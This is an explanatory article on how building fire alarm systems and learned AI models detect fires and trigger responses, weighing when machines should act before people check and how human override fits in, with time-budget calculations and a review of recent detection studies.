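# Autonomous AI in building fire response: what machines may decide and when people must be able to override them

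## How a building's fire systems respond, and who controls them

A fire alarm system detects a fire in a building, warns the people inside and activates other safety equipment. Its fire alarm control unit is a panel that receives signals from detectors and commands alarms, fans, doors and lifts. These systems acted without waiting for a person long before anyone connected artificial intelligence (AI) to them. AI adds learned models, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Engineers now train these models to judge whether there is a fire, choose escape routes and help handle emergency calls. Each use raises the question of what the machine may decide alone and when a person must be able to override it with a command that takes precedence over the automatic one. The answer depends on what the older equipment already does and how little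 time there is to act in a fire.

### From first smoke to the arrival of crews

Suppose a printer catches fire on the sixth floor of an office tower and smoke rises into a ceiling detector. In the common photoelectric type, smoke scatters light onto a light-sensitive cell, according to *A Guide to Fire Alarm Basics*, which introduces the alarm rules of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), the main American fire standards body. An older "conventional" detector only closes a switch, so the panel shows just the zone in alarm. An "addressable" detector also transmits its identity, so the panel can show a specific location. *Plans Review of Fire Alarm Systems* (National Fire Academy, 2023) gives the example "First floor rear hall smoke". Some detectors send a measured value such as smoke density, which software in the control unit compares with a set point.

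The control unit then starts the alarm. NFPA 72, the American fire alarm code, allows ten seconds between the detector operating and the alarm sounding, according to NFPA Journal (2022). In a tall building, the first warning may go only to the fire floor and the floors directly above and below it, with the other floors warned later.

The control unit sends other commands through relays, which are electrically operated switches. It cuts power to the electromagnets that normally hold the fire doors open, and the doors swing shut. Ventilation stops on the fire floor, and dampers, the movable flaps inside ducts, close so that the ducts do not spread smoke. Separate fans extract smoke or raise the air pressure in the stairs to keep smoke out. If a detector in the lift lobby senses smoke, the lifts travel to a designated level, usually the street, and stay there. If the smoke is in the street-level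 lobby, they go to an alternate level, typically one floor up.

Sprinklers work without software, except in pre-action systems, where a control unit must first release water into the pipes. The Fire Protection Association's *How do fire sprinklers work?* explains that a glass bulb of heat-sensitive liquid or a fusible link keeps each head shut until heat releases it. The City of Charleston's *How Fire Sprinklers Work* gives the release temperature as 135 to 165°F (57 to 74°C), and adds that neither smoke nor a smoke alarm can open a head and that only the head closest to the fire operates. Once water flows, it pushes a vane in the pipe, which closes a switch, and the control unit raises the alarm. The alarm can come late, since NFPA 72 permits up to 100 seconds between the first flow of water and the alarm to reduce nuisance alarms.

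Meanwhile, a transmitter sends the alarm to a supervising station, a staffed centre that monitors many buildings. An operator there passes it to the public dispatch centre, which sends crews. Some cities have a direct line from the building to the dispatch centre instead. SecurityInfoWatch's *Fire & Life Safety*, a trade column, estimates that the code's time allowances for relaying an alarm through a supervising station add up to about three minutes before the fire service is notified, and up to 4.5 minutes where the fire service requires someone to verify the alarm first.

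### The cause-and-effect matrix

Engineers record all these connections in a cause-and-effect matrix, also known as an input/output matrix, which is a table listing the building actions each signal triggers. The matrix below condenses the Los Angeles Fire Department's *Policy for Sequence of Operations* (2002), a guideline for high-rise buildings. The actions apply to the floor in alarm, except for lift recall and stair pressurisation.

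| Signal received | Sound alarm | Stop ventilation | Extract smoke | Close held-open doors | Recall lifts | Pressurise stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual call point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Area smoke or heat detector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lift-lobby smoke detector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lift-shaft detector | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
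| Sprinkler water flow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sprinkler valve tampering | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Power failure | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

All of these signals also appear in the building's fire control room and at a remote station staffed day and night. A tampered valve triggers no other response, because it requires a repair rather than an evacuation.

Cities require different responses to the same signal. Under the City of Little Rock's *Fire Alarm Sequence of Events Generic Checklist*, a manual call point sounds the alarm on all floors and recalls the lifts; in Los Angeles it does neither. Moore (2016) reports in *Many Systems, One Control* that NFPA 72 allows only detectors in the lift lobbies, shafts and machinery spaces to start a recall, unless local rules differ. In Little Rock, one activated smoke detector in a ventilation duct only sends a message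 to the panel, while two trigger the full response. Requiring a second detector is a crude way to handle doubtful evidence without AI.

These tables all use fixed logic, meaning rules that people write and test in advance, so that a given input always produces the same output. The National Fire Academy teaches plan reviewers that the matrix is the basis for programming an addressable control unit, and that whoever changes the programming should update the matrix. Inspectors can then check the building against the matrix. A tester can, for example, set off the lobby detector and see where the lift goes. For high-rises, the International Code Council's *Chapter 9 Fire Protection and Life Safety Systems*, a model building code, requires the linked systems to be tested together before anyone moves in, and again at least every ten years.

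### What a learned model changes

A learned model that checks camera images for fire outputs a number, such as 0.83, which its designers treat as the probability that the image shows flames or smoke. Another model may forecast how smoke will spread. Someone still has to decide what the building should do in response to these outputs, including how high the number must be before the alarm sounds and what should happen when it falls just below that threshold.

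A trained model and an ordinary smoke detector both compare a number with a threshold, and the model, like the detector, can give the same output for the same input every time. But the detector's number is a physical quantity that a laboratory can reproduce. New Zealand's official design method, the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *C Protection from Fire Verification Method C/VM2* (2025), assumes that a smoke detector of normal sensitivity operates at an optical density of 0.097 per metre, and a laboratory can test a detector by filling a chamber with smoke of that density. The model calculates its number from a great many parameters fitted to example images. These parameters contain no written rule, such as "steam from a kettle is not smoke", that a reviewer could check. Reviewers can only run the model on many test cases and count the errors, and the count is reliable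 only for conditions that resemble the test cases.

If the model's output only adds a row to the matrix, so that a reading above 0.9 is treated like a signal from one more smoke detector, fixed logic still determines every action that follows, and inspectors can test it as before. But if the model chooses the action itself, such as which of four exits to recommend as the fire moves, nobody can write out the full matrix beforehand.

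### The time budget

Fire engineers judge whether people can get out by comparing two durations, both counted from ignition. The available safe escape time (ASET) ends when smoke, heat or toxic gas makes a space untenable, which Zuccaro (2009), in *Fire safety engineering concerning evacuation from buildings*, defines as the point where a person there can probably no longer save themselves. The required safe escape time (RSET) ends when the occupants have reached safety. The safety margin is ASET minus RSET. In the New Zealand method,

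RSET = detection + warning + delay before moving + (walking time or queueing time, whichever is longer).

One example is an open-plan office floor with 100 people and two exits, each with one self-closing door. The example assumes that the detector operates 60 seconds after ignition and that the floor becomes untenable after 300 seconds, though an engineer would get both figures from a fire model of the actual room. The other figures come from the New Zealand method. Warning takes 30 seconds. Office workers in the room where the fire starts are awake and know the building, so they are assumed to take only another 30 seconds to start moving. They walk at no more than 1.2 metres per second, so a 36-metre walk takes at least 30 seconds. A self-closing door passes at most 50 people a minute, so the 50 people at each exit need at least 60 seconds to get through. The calculation uses the 60 seconds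 because queuing takes longer than walking.

| Seconds | Alarm at once | 60-second wait for a person | 180-second wait for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (assumed) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 180 |
| Warning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Delay before moving | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Travel, including the queue | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **RSET** | **180** | **240** | **360** |
| ASET (assumed) | 300 | 300 | 300 |
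| **Margin** | **120** | **60** | **−60** |

A one-minute check uses half of the two-minute margin, and with a three-minute check the last people are still on the floor a minute after it becomes untenable. If the fire blocks one exit, all 100 people queue at the other, which adds another minute and eliminates the margin even with a one-minute check.

The three-minute figure comes from American practice. NFPA 72 allows a "positive alarm sequence" if the local authority approves it. According to *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification*, in the magazine *Electrical Contractor*, staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge the first detector's signal at the panel, and trained people then have 180 seconds to investigate and reset the system. If they miss either deadline, the alarm sounds automatically. It also sounds if a second detector activates, so a fast fire would often shorten the delay.

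There are other reasons to read the table with caution. The New Zealand method leaves out the slow early phase of a fire, which gives real occupants extra time, and people who can see the smoke may leave before any alarm. But the table's weakest number, the 30-second delay before people start moving, makes the margin look too large. Zuccaro reproduces British figures for this delay in offices: under one minute where staff give live spoken instructions, three minutes with recorded messages, and more than four minutes with a plain alarm signal and untrained staff. With a four-minute delay, the margin in the table falls to −90 seconds even with no wait. On these figures, the kind of warning affects the margin more than a one-minute check does.

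Delays in real fires can be even longer. Kuligowski and Hoskins (2010), in *Occupant Behavior in a High-rise Office Building Fire*, analysed 375 questionnaires about a 2008 fire in a 32-storey American office building. People reported taking an average of 10.4 minutes, with a range of 1 to 45, between first becoming aware of the incident and entering an exit. That average does not belong in the budget above, partly because it rests on volunteers' memories. Part of the delay also came from people following automatic messages, which had told most floors that they were safe and should wait for instructions.

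### Who can decide, and what they can see

Occupants are closest to the fire. They smell the smoke or see a colleague running, within seconds if they are in the same room as the fire, and they can leave, call the emergency number or operate a manual call point. They know almost nothing about other floors, but through the system's fixed logic, operating a call point can change the instructions people there receive. In the 2008 fire, someone operated a call point on the sixth floor within five minutes of the first message, and the system automatically told people on floors five to seven to go down three floors, just after instructing them to stay.

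The control unit, or a remote display connected to it, shows building staff the location of each detector in alarm but not the fire itself. From there they can acknowledge, silence and reset alarms, and in many towers speak to every floor. In 2008, the live order to evacuate the whole building came from the fire command center about 15 minutes after the automatic messages.

The fire in the 62-storey First Interstate Bank tower in Los Angeles on 4 May 1988 showed how much harm a mistake at this desk can do. Detectors on the 12th floor went off at around 10:30 in the evening. Security staff took it for a false alarm and deactivated them, according to *Interstate Bank Building Fire Los Angeles 1988*, a summary by the US standards institute NIST. The Los Angeles Fire Department's timeline shows that they reset three detectors at 10:32 and four more at 10:34. At 10:36 detectors from the 12th to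 the 30th floor were in alarm, and a maintenance worker took a service lift up to look and died in it. The fire service first heard of the fire at 10:37, from three callers outside the building. The staff had still not reported the fire seven minutes after the first signal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report of High-Rise Blaze Delayed, Fire Officials Say*. The detectors had worked, and the staff could stop the alarm from a desk, but one of them had to go to the fire to check whether it was real.

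A supervising-station operator sees less than the guard does, only a coded signal that distinguishes a fire alarm from a closed valve or a broken wire. The operator can telephone the building or the dispatch centre but normally cannot control fans or doors. Dispatchers also have what callers tell them, and they direct fire crews but do not control building systems. In Los Angeles, dispatchers had only the callers' reports, and they sent the first crews at 10:38.

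The incident commander, the fire officer in charge at the scene, arrives last but has the widest control, including a firefighters' smoke control panel whose manual commands override the automatic ones. In Los Angeles, the first battalion chief took only two minutes to get there but still arrived about ten minutes after the first detector operated. In the office example, the floor should be empty after three minutes and is untenable after five, while relaying the alarm through a supervising station may alone take three minutes. On the floor where a fire starts, therefore, only people already in the building can check or correct a machine in time.

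## When a machine should act before a person checks

Checking an alarm takes time that occupants may need to escape, so engineers have to decide in advance which automatic actions will wait for a person. They may decide differently for two actions that the same detector triggers. A false alarm from kettle steam would interrupt an office's work for a few minutes if it only set off the sirens, but it could injure someone in the room if it released extinguishing gas.

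### Four levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out how to decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The scale for choosing an action has ten levels, from a machine that offers no help to one that acts and ignores people. Four broader levels cover most of what fire systems do.

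| Level | Fire example | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | A display forecasts where smoke will spread, and a fire commander decides whether to open a roof vent | Nothing happens |
| Act after consent | A signal sounds only at a staffed desk, and someone there must start the general alarm | Nothing happens |
| Act unless vetoed | The general alarm sounds after a set time unless trained staff cancel it | The alarm sounds late |
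| Act alone | The general alarm sounds within ten seconds of detection | The alarm has already sounded |

The first example is still mostly a proposal. NFPA Journal (2024) describes a "digital twin", a live computer model of a burning building that could show a commander where the fire is and how conditions might change from minute to minute. The commander could then open a ceiling window with a click. Experts told the magazine that this may be years away.

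The vast majority of American fire alarm systems sound the alarm at once. The code allows consent and veto arrangements only as exceptions, and people sometimes confuse the two. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Alarms & Detection* (2012) calls the consent version a "presignal" system. The veto version is the positive alarm sequence, with its three-minute limit on checking. A presignal system also needs the local authority's approval, but the code sets no limit on how long the person at the desk may take, according to Electrical Contractor. It must also cover the whole alarm system, whereas a positive alarm sequence can be limited to a few detectors or certain hours. A theatre, for example, might use one only during performances with stage smoke. Since 2022 the code has let authorities approve the positive alarm sequence for manual call points, so staff can now veto an alarm that another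 person raised, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *An overview of fire alarm notification strategies*.

Critics of the ten-level scale object that it treats more automation as less human control. More automation need not mean less control. Smoke fans, for example, start without anyone's consent, but fire crews can take control of them afterwards. The levels describe what happens before the machine acts, and a system at any level can still have an override.

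### The act-or-wait formula

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value, calculated by multiplying each possible gain or loss by its probability and adding the results. Their method requires knowing how often each misses failures and raises false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones, and the probability of a failure. The same reasoning can be used to decide whether a machine should act as soon as a detector signals or wait while a person checks.

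| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that there is a fire, given the signal | 0.05 |
| C | Cost of acting when there is no fire | 1 or 200 |
| f | Chance that the person wrongly confirms a fire | 0.1 |
| L | Loss from the delay if the fire is real | 20 |
| m | Chance that the person wrongly cancels a real alarm | 0.05 |
| M | Further loss if they do | 1,000 |

If the machine acts at once, the only avoidable cost arises when there is no fire, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C.

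If it waits, there are two ways to lose. When there is no fire, the person may confirm one anyway, which costs (1 − p)fC on average. When there is a fire, the delay always costs L, and a wrong cancellation adds M with probability m, which comes to p(L + mM). Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)C < (1 − p)fC + p(L + mM).

Moving the fC term to the left gives the rule:

**Act at once if (1 − p)(1 − f)C < p(L + mM).**

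The left side is the loss the check prevents by stopping needless actions, and the right side is the loss it causes when the fire is real.

The values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real building. Their unit is the cost of one needless alarm. An action with C = 200 might be a gas release or a factory shutdown.

| | Alarm (C = 1) | Costly action (C = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by the check | 0.855 | 171 |
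| Cost of the check | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Cheaper choice | Act at once | Wait |
| Act at once if p exceeds | 1.3% | 72% |

Solving the rule for p gives the break-even probability in the last row, (1 − f)C / [(1 − f)C + L + mM]. The same weak detector signal can therefore justify an immediate alarm but fall far short of justifying the costly action. With p at 0.05, the machine should act alone whenever a needless action costs less than about 4.1 times as much as an alarm.

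Even if the person checking never made a mistake, so that f and m were both zero, sounding the alarm at once would still be slightly better, because the check would avoid 0.95 units of loss and add 1.0. With the original values, a check during a real fire adds 70 units of loss, 50 of them from the chance that the person wrongly cancels the alarm. The guards in the First Interstate tower made this mistake when they reset the detectors.

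The choice between requiring consent and allowing a veto matters when nobody answers a waiting system's signal. Under the consent rule, the machine does not respond even to a real fire, so the expected loss is pM, or 50. Under the veto rule, the machine eventually acts, and the expected loss from acting needlessly is (1 − p)C, or 0.95 for the alarm and 190 for the more disruptive action. So if an alarm has to wait at all, it should sound when nobody answers, as in the positive alarm sequence, while the more disruptive action should stay off until someone approves it.

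An override after the event also matters because it lowers C. If crews can reverse an action quickly, the machine can act first and let them correct it. Staff can silence a siren and call people back to their desks, for example, but they cannot put released gas back into its cylinders.

The exceptions in American codes roughly follow this reasoning. *Electrical Contractor* lists operating rooms, occupied stadiums and large production lines as places that might benefit from time to investigate, and a needless evacuation does far more harm in these places than in an office. Hospitals may also send the first signal only to a nurses' station, because many patients cannot leave unaided. *Consulting-Specifying Engineer* warns that without other protection, such as sprinklers and fire-resistant construction, the risk of a delayed alarm could outweigh the benefit. Such protection reduces L and M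 in the formula.

### Where the formula misleads

The probability p may be wrong. A learned model can assign an 80% chance of fire to each of a set of camera images when only half of them show one. The machine would then take the costly action when it should wait, because 80% is above that action's break-even value of 72% and the true figure of 50% is below it. The same error would not affect the decision to sound the alarm, because both figures are far above the alarm's break-even value of 1.3%. Unusual fires make such errors more likely. NFPA Journal (2024) reports a panel member's warning that AI plans for the middle of the bell curve while emergency services "live at the fringes".

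The loss L also varies with the length of the delay. In the office example, a one-minute check fitted within the safety margin, but a three-minute check did not. Making a check slightly longer may therefore turn an almost harmless delay into a fatal one. A designer needs a separate value of L for each length of delay, and even a short delay could have a high L if the fire grows quickly or an exit is blocked.

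Electrical Contractor describes one building owner who wanted to ignore the first alarm for some time, and another who wanted no alarm until the fire service had arrived and judged whether it was needed. The owner bears much of C, in lost trade and annoyed tenants, but the occupants bear most of L and M. Adding these up as if they fell on one person hides the conflict of interest. That conflict is a good reason to require approval for any delay from the local authority, which does not lose money when an office empties.

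Repeated false alarms also make people slower to respond to the next one, which C = 1 doesn't include. If that later harm were more than about three times the immediate harm of a needless alarm, the total would exceed 4.1 and waiting would look better. But delaying every alarm is a poor remedy for a bad detector. Electrical Contractor says that delay options are not meant for systems prone to nuisance alarms, and that owners should find and fix the fault. A better detector raises p in the formula.

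People may check less carefully once they trust the machine. Firehouse's *AI for Today's Fire Service* mentions a developer of fire service software who plants deliberate surprises in AI outputs to see whether users catch them, and most do not. This anecdote is about reading documents rather than checking alarms, but it suggests that f could be far above 0.1. Even a poor checker can be worth having when the action is costly. With f = 0.9, the person stops only one needless action in ten, which still saves 19 units for a cost of 3.5. The check stops being worthwhile only when the person confirms more than about 98% of false signals.

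Real systems also have more options than the two in the formula. With "alarm verification", a smoke detector that senses smoke resets itself and checks again within a minute, and the control unit accepts the alarm only if the smoke is still there. This adds some delay but involves no person who could wrongly cancel the alarm. Designers should not stack such delays, however. According to the handbook to the American code, as quoted in Electrical Contractor, the code is not intended to permit "multiple or compounded delays".

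Expected value is only one possible criterion, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss others. A designer who only wanted to avoid the worst outcome would have the machine act at once in both examples, since the loss from acting needlessly is at most 200 and the loss from waiting can reach 1,020. But that criterion does not depend on p, so a machine following it would release gas at any trace of smoke.

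### Who should have the final say

Many people in the fire sector want humans to keep the final decision. Andy Speake, who chairs a forum on connected devices at the Fire Industry Association (FIA), a British trade body, argues in the FIA's *How can AI Transform Fire Safety in Homes?* (2025) that life safety systems must remain under human control. In the United States, Arlington fire chief David Povlitz told NFPA Journal that AI can never replace firefighters' knowledge and decision-making, and that "we can't just take our hands off the digital wheel".

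Their best argument is that an officer at the scene may have context the model lacks. The officer may know that a contractor is welding on the third floor, or notice that a fire is behaving unlike any in the training data. The model's p is least reliable in these cases, and an experienced officer's m and f may be low. If the action is also costly or hard to reverse, the formula supports waiting. It also supports Speake on one of his examples, in which landlords use sensor data to decide whether a problem needs maintenance or an emergency response, because maintenance can usually wait for a person to read the data.

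Requiring human consent for every decision, though, is unworkable. It would delay ordinary alarms, for which a check loses about four times what it saves, and it would ban equipment that has worked automatically for decades. Speake himself describes AI adjusting the sensitivity of a smoke alarm as dust builds up in a room. That is a safety decision, and a landlord could hardly approve each adjustment. *Safe and Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Urban Fire Forum, a group of metropolitan fire chiefs, offers a more workable rule. It asks that systems support human decisions and that people be able to override AI "when necessary", which still allows a machine to act before a person checks.

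Some developers of autonomous fire prevention think that people are too slow. One is Anthony Parfitt, who has a commercial interest in that view as the founder and chairman of Ci Global, which sells such a system. In *The Future of Fire Safety*, he complains that a smoke detector can only sound the alarm, and someone must then respond in time. He argues that no person can watch every electrical socket in every building day and night. His company's sockets cut their own power when they detect overheating, overload or arcing, even if the network is down.

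This argument is persuasive for a socket that powers a lamp, because cutting the power does little harm and waiting for a person could allow a fire to start. But C depends on what is plugged in, and cutting the power to a home ventilator could endanger the person using it. Parfitt gives no figures for how often the sockets cut power needlessly, which a buyer would need to estimate p. The argument is also weaker for actions with larger consequences. The same product range includes lasers that project escape routes onto floors and walls, and a wrong route could lead people into smoke. Parfitt still sees a role for people, and presents the technology as a support that gives fire professionals time to assess and intervene.

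Speed alone does not guarantee a better decision. *FireGround* (Zu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people controlling firefighting robots in simulated homes, in 300-second runs where the fire kept spreading while they deliberated and acted. Using camera images alone, teams of four people scored 42% for saving property, against 32% for the best of five models. The people also did better at protecting residents' health, by 49% to 38%. One model, GPT-6.1 Terra, got more residents out than the human teams, 67% against 58%. Only 15 people took part, and the study did not test the strongest models available in November 2026, so the gap may not last.

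The models also had to decide whether to act or wait in a task where one robot searched for fires. Zu and colleagues gave them written data on whatever the robot could see. GPT-6.1 Terra explored 72% of the home and scored 19% for saving property, while Claude Haiku 5.5 explored 37% and scored 24%. Exploring more did not lead to a better score, perhaps because the fires grew in the meantime. If a machine takes time to investigate, L remains even when no person is involved in the decision.

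The third position, which comes from industrial plants, is that neither people nor machines should be able to command an unsafe step. In Control Global's *The philosophy of fire alarms and safety* (2024), an engineer describes a design in which a confirmed fire in the control building shuts down the whole process area. Béla Lipták, a safety consultant, replies that a full shutdown can be as dangerous as the fire, for example if it turns off cooling. He also objects to relying on human control, because operators at Chernobyl had switched off automatic safety systems before the accident. He wants a third layer that checks the consequences of each command and overrules it if it is unsafe, whether a person or a machine gave it.

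In terms of the formula, this layer would estimate the harm from a command just before the equipment carries it out. Simple versions already exist as fixed rules, such as the one that keeps recalled lifts away from a smoky street-level lobby. That rule works because it depends on a single detector signal. A layer that judged any command would have to predict the command's effect on the fire. Opening a vent, for example, can help in one room and feed the fire in another.

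*FireWorldBench* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on such predictions, using 9,074 questions built from 494 simulated fires and 26 groups of events modelled on real ones. The hardest category covers what would happen if someone changed an opening, an exhaust fan or the method of suppression. The general-purpose models tested showed limits in this kind of reasoning, and further training on fire data improved the results substantially. Good answers about simulated fires would not by themselves justify letting a model veto a fire officer's command.

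The third layer would make mistakes too. Suppose one command in 100 is unsafe, the layer catches 90% of these, and an unsafe command does as much harm as blocking a safe one. The layer then does more good than harm only if it wrongly blocks fewer than about one safe command in 110. That is a demanding standard for software that must predict a fire. Lipták also does not explain who could overrule the layer when it is wrong.

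Other engineers in Control Global would rather keep a person in the loop. H. S. Gambhir suggests giving operators a manual shutdown button to press once they are sure. This is the consent level, and it fits an action with a very high C. Jake Brodsky agrees that people should stay involved until instruments become more reliable, but he warns that when automation that usually works well fails, operators who have rarely worked without it will not know what to do. If he is right, m rises as people get less practice.

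## Deciding that there is a fire

Before a building can respond to a fire, its detectors have to distinguish the fire from steam, dust and burnt toast. They can miss a real fire or give a false alarm. Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces misses but adds false alarms. Learned models might reduce both, because they can use more evidence than a smoke detector's single measurement.

### From a measurement to an alarm

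An ordinary smoke detector compares one measurement with a set threshold. The photoelectric type measures scattered light. In New Zealand's design method, the optical density of 0.097 per metre means that smoke blocks about 20% of a light beam over one metre. The ionisation type measures a small current through air that a weak radioactive source has made conductive, and smoke particles reduce that current. Neither type identifies the particles. Dust, cooking fumes and exhaust often scatter and absorb light much as smoke does, according to *A multi-wavelength multi-task learning framework for risk-aware fire source classification*. *BiLSTM-LN-SA*, a paper on a machine-learning alternative, adds that water vapour and insects can also set off a detector.

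A multi-sensor detector measures smoke along with heat, carbon monoxide or both. Steam from a shower scatters light as smoke does but contains no carbon monoxide, while a smouldering cable gives off both smoke and carbon monoxide. A fixed rule could therefore raise the alarm only for dense smoke when the other readings are normal, but for thin smoke too when one of them is rising. The detector would then respond less to steam and sooner to many fires, but later to a fire that produced smoke with little heat or carbon monoxide.

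A learned model can replace that written rule. *Warehouse Fire Detection System Based on Multi-Sensor Information Fusion* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects temperature, carbon monoxide and smoke readings by radio and discards outliers. A small neural network converts the remaining readings into a fire probability. Written rules then choose the alarm level based on this probability, how long the signs have lasted and how much protection the warehouse needs.

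In *TERRA*, Kazemi and McCann (2026) spread fire detection over nine sensor units in one room. Each unit feeds about two minutes of readings into a neural network. The readings cover 15 quantities, including gases, particles and temperature. In the simpler version of the system, a receiver averages the nine resulting probabilities and compares the average with a threshold. Averaging limits the effect of one faulty unit, but it can also hide a small fire that is close to only one unit. If one unit gives 0.9 and the other eight give 0.05, the average is only 0.14.

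A camera system starts with a single video frame, in which a learned model draws boxes around areas that resemble flame or smoke and scores each one from 0 to 1. The software then turns these scores into one decision. It can use the highest score or a rule called noisy-OR, which combines several low scores into a higher one. If the boxes score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the highest score is 0.3, but noisy-OR gives 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.55. At a threshold of 0.5, only noisy-OR would raise an alarm.

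Camera systems can also wait to see whether signs of fire persist before raising an alarm. The system in *A Multi-Stage Computer Vision Framework for Real-Time Fire Detection* (Taş, 2026) discards detections that contain no movement, such as a steady indicator lamp, because flames flicker. It also ignores zones that the owner has marked as normally hot, such as the area around a furnace. By default, it raises an alarm only when fire or smoke has persisted for two seconds. *STV-FSANet* (Ghimire, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a second learned model to check detections over time. The software links overlapping detection boxes from successive frames into a track, and the second model classifies the track as fire, smoke or neither. After one second of video, the model's accuracy was within half a percentage point of its final level. It rejected 90.2% of the false tracks and classified the rest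 as fire or smoke.

### What recent tests measured

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two publicly available camera models on 4,306 images from D-Fire, a public collection of scenes with and without fire or smoke. At the same threshold of 0.5, one model missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and the other missed 8.4%. The same score can therefore mean different things in different models, and an installer who copies a threshold from one product to another could double the number of missed fires.

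Sandireddy addresses this by choosing the threshold using images already known to show fire or smoke. The software ranks these images by score. With 1,150 images and a target of missing at most 5%, it sets the threshold at the 57th lowest score. A new fire image of the same kind is equally likely to land at any place in the ranking, so its chance of scoring below the threshold is at most 57 in 1,151, or just under 5%.

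The method met its targets on average, but stricter targets caused many more false alarms. When Sandireddy allowed a 5% miss rate, the models gave false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of the images without fire or smoke. When he allowed only 1%, they gave false alarms on 6.7% to 21.9%. The models drew no box on some of the hardest fire images, so no threshold could recover them. They also fell short of the overall target on images that showed smoke without flames, the way many fires begin. At the 5% setting, they detected only about 92% and 91% of these images.

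Kazemi and McCann's sensor network missed 1.81% of its fire examples while giving false alarms on no more than 1% of the others. The data came from *Indoor Fire Dataset with Distributed Multi-Sensor Nodes*, for which Pascal V (2023) recorded four kinds of fire three times each in a standard test room. Six further runs used ethanol, deodorant and hairspray to imitate harmless disturbances. Kazemi and McCann cut the recordings into short stretches, which gave 2,805 test examples. The recordings included only 12 fires, so the result is less certain than the number of examples suggests. A false-alarm rate of 1% would also be too high for continuous use, because a system that gave a false alarm in 1% of the 720 two-minute periods in a day would give about seven a day.

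| Study | Test data | Fire detection | False alarms | Time gained over smoke detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandireddy, 5% setting | 4,306 images | About 95% of fire and smoke images | 1.2–3.0% of other images | Not measured |
| Kazemi and McCann | 12 fires and 6 harmless releases in a test room, plus background periods | 98.2% of fire examples | At most 1% of other examples | Not measured |
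| Taş | 18 fire clips and 79.6 seconds of non-fire video | 44–61% of clips | 0–2 alarms | Not measured |

None of these three studies tested its system during a fire in an occupied building. Taş's system typically gave its first alarm within one to three seconds, but he did not compare it with a smoke detector. His false-alarm test lasted only 79.6 seconds. A system that gave one false alarm a minute on average would have about a one-in-four chance of giving none in that time.

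Other results have similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues report 42% fewer false alarms than a single sensor and a 35% shorter response time in warehouse field tests, but they trained their network on simulated fires. NYU Tandon's *AI system detects fires before alarms sound, NYU study shows* reports 80.6% detection accuracy for software that uses existing security cameras. The software analyses a frame in 0.016 seconds, but it cannot detect a fire behind a cupboard until flame or smoke comes into the camera's view. NYU Tandon describes the extra minutes for evacuation only as a potential benefit.

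There is better evidence that gas sensors can give earlier warning, though again it comes from laboratories. *Autonomous Hazardous Gas Detection Systems*, a review, describes an experiment in which gas sensors and commercial smoke detectors were placed in a 272-litre chamber. A statistical model trained on the gas readings sometimes raised the alarm before the photoelectric detectors did. Results from such a small chamber are of little use for estimating how long the gas would take to reach a sensor across an office.

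### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if fires are rare enough. Suppose a large group of buildings has 100,000 events a year that could set off a detector, and 100 of these are fires. The rest are steam, dust and other harmless disturbances. A detector that responds to 99% of the fires and only 1% of the harmless events gives 99 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

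The general formula is

P(fire given an alarm) = sb / [sb + r(1 − b)],

where s is the detection rate, r is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, the share of events that are fires. In the example, raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the share of real alarms only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. In the act-or-wait calculation, 9% was enough to justify sounding an ordinary alarm at once but far too low for the costly action.

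Test results can hide this problem because fires are far more common in laboratory tests than in buildings. KeAi Publishing's *Machine learning hybrid dynamic best model selection algorithm for real-time fire prediction* describes a system that chooses among five learned models using smoke, temperature and humidity readings. In controlled tests with smoke and petroleum fires, 99.37% of its fire predictions were correct, it recognised 99.79% of the fire readings, and its overall accuracy was 99.57%. These figures imply that about half of the test readings came from fires and that the system mistook about 0.7% of the other readings for fires. At the same rates, if one in every 1,000 events were a fire, only about 13% of its alarms would be real.

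Fire services in England recorded 260,577 false alarms and 158,659 fires in the year to June 2026, according to Fire Risk Assessment Network's *Fire Statistics*, which republishes government data. Equipment caused 178,003 of the false alarms, people who honestly believed there was a fire caused 77,028, and malicious callers caused 5,546. International Fire and Safety Journal's *Fire and rescue services in England attend 600,000 incidents* gives a slightly lower total of 251,852 false alarms for 2024.

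At least 82% of the automatic alarms in these figures were false. The figures do not show how many real fires automatic alarms reported, so this minimum assumes they reported all 39,478 fires in homes and other buildings. People who saw the fires probably reported many of them, so the true share is likely to be higher. The figures also omit false alarms that staff dealt with without the fire service.

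Better product standards do not necessarily prevent nuisance alarms. A newer American standard for home smoke alarms includes a test meant to reduce alarms from cooking. When NIST researchers cooked bacon, toast and other foods near alarms built to that standard, they still got nuisance alarms. Thomas Cleary, who took part in the study, says in Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *NIST research tests new smoke alarm standards* that the new alarms "weren't universally better at not going off during cooking".

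### Checking before the alarm sounds

Designers can also reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence after the first signal. American rules allow several ways to do this, and each works best against a different cause of false alarms.

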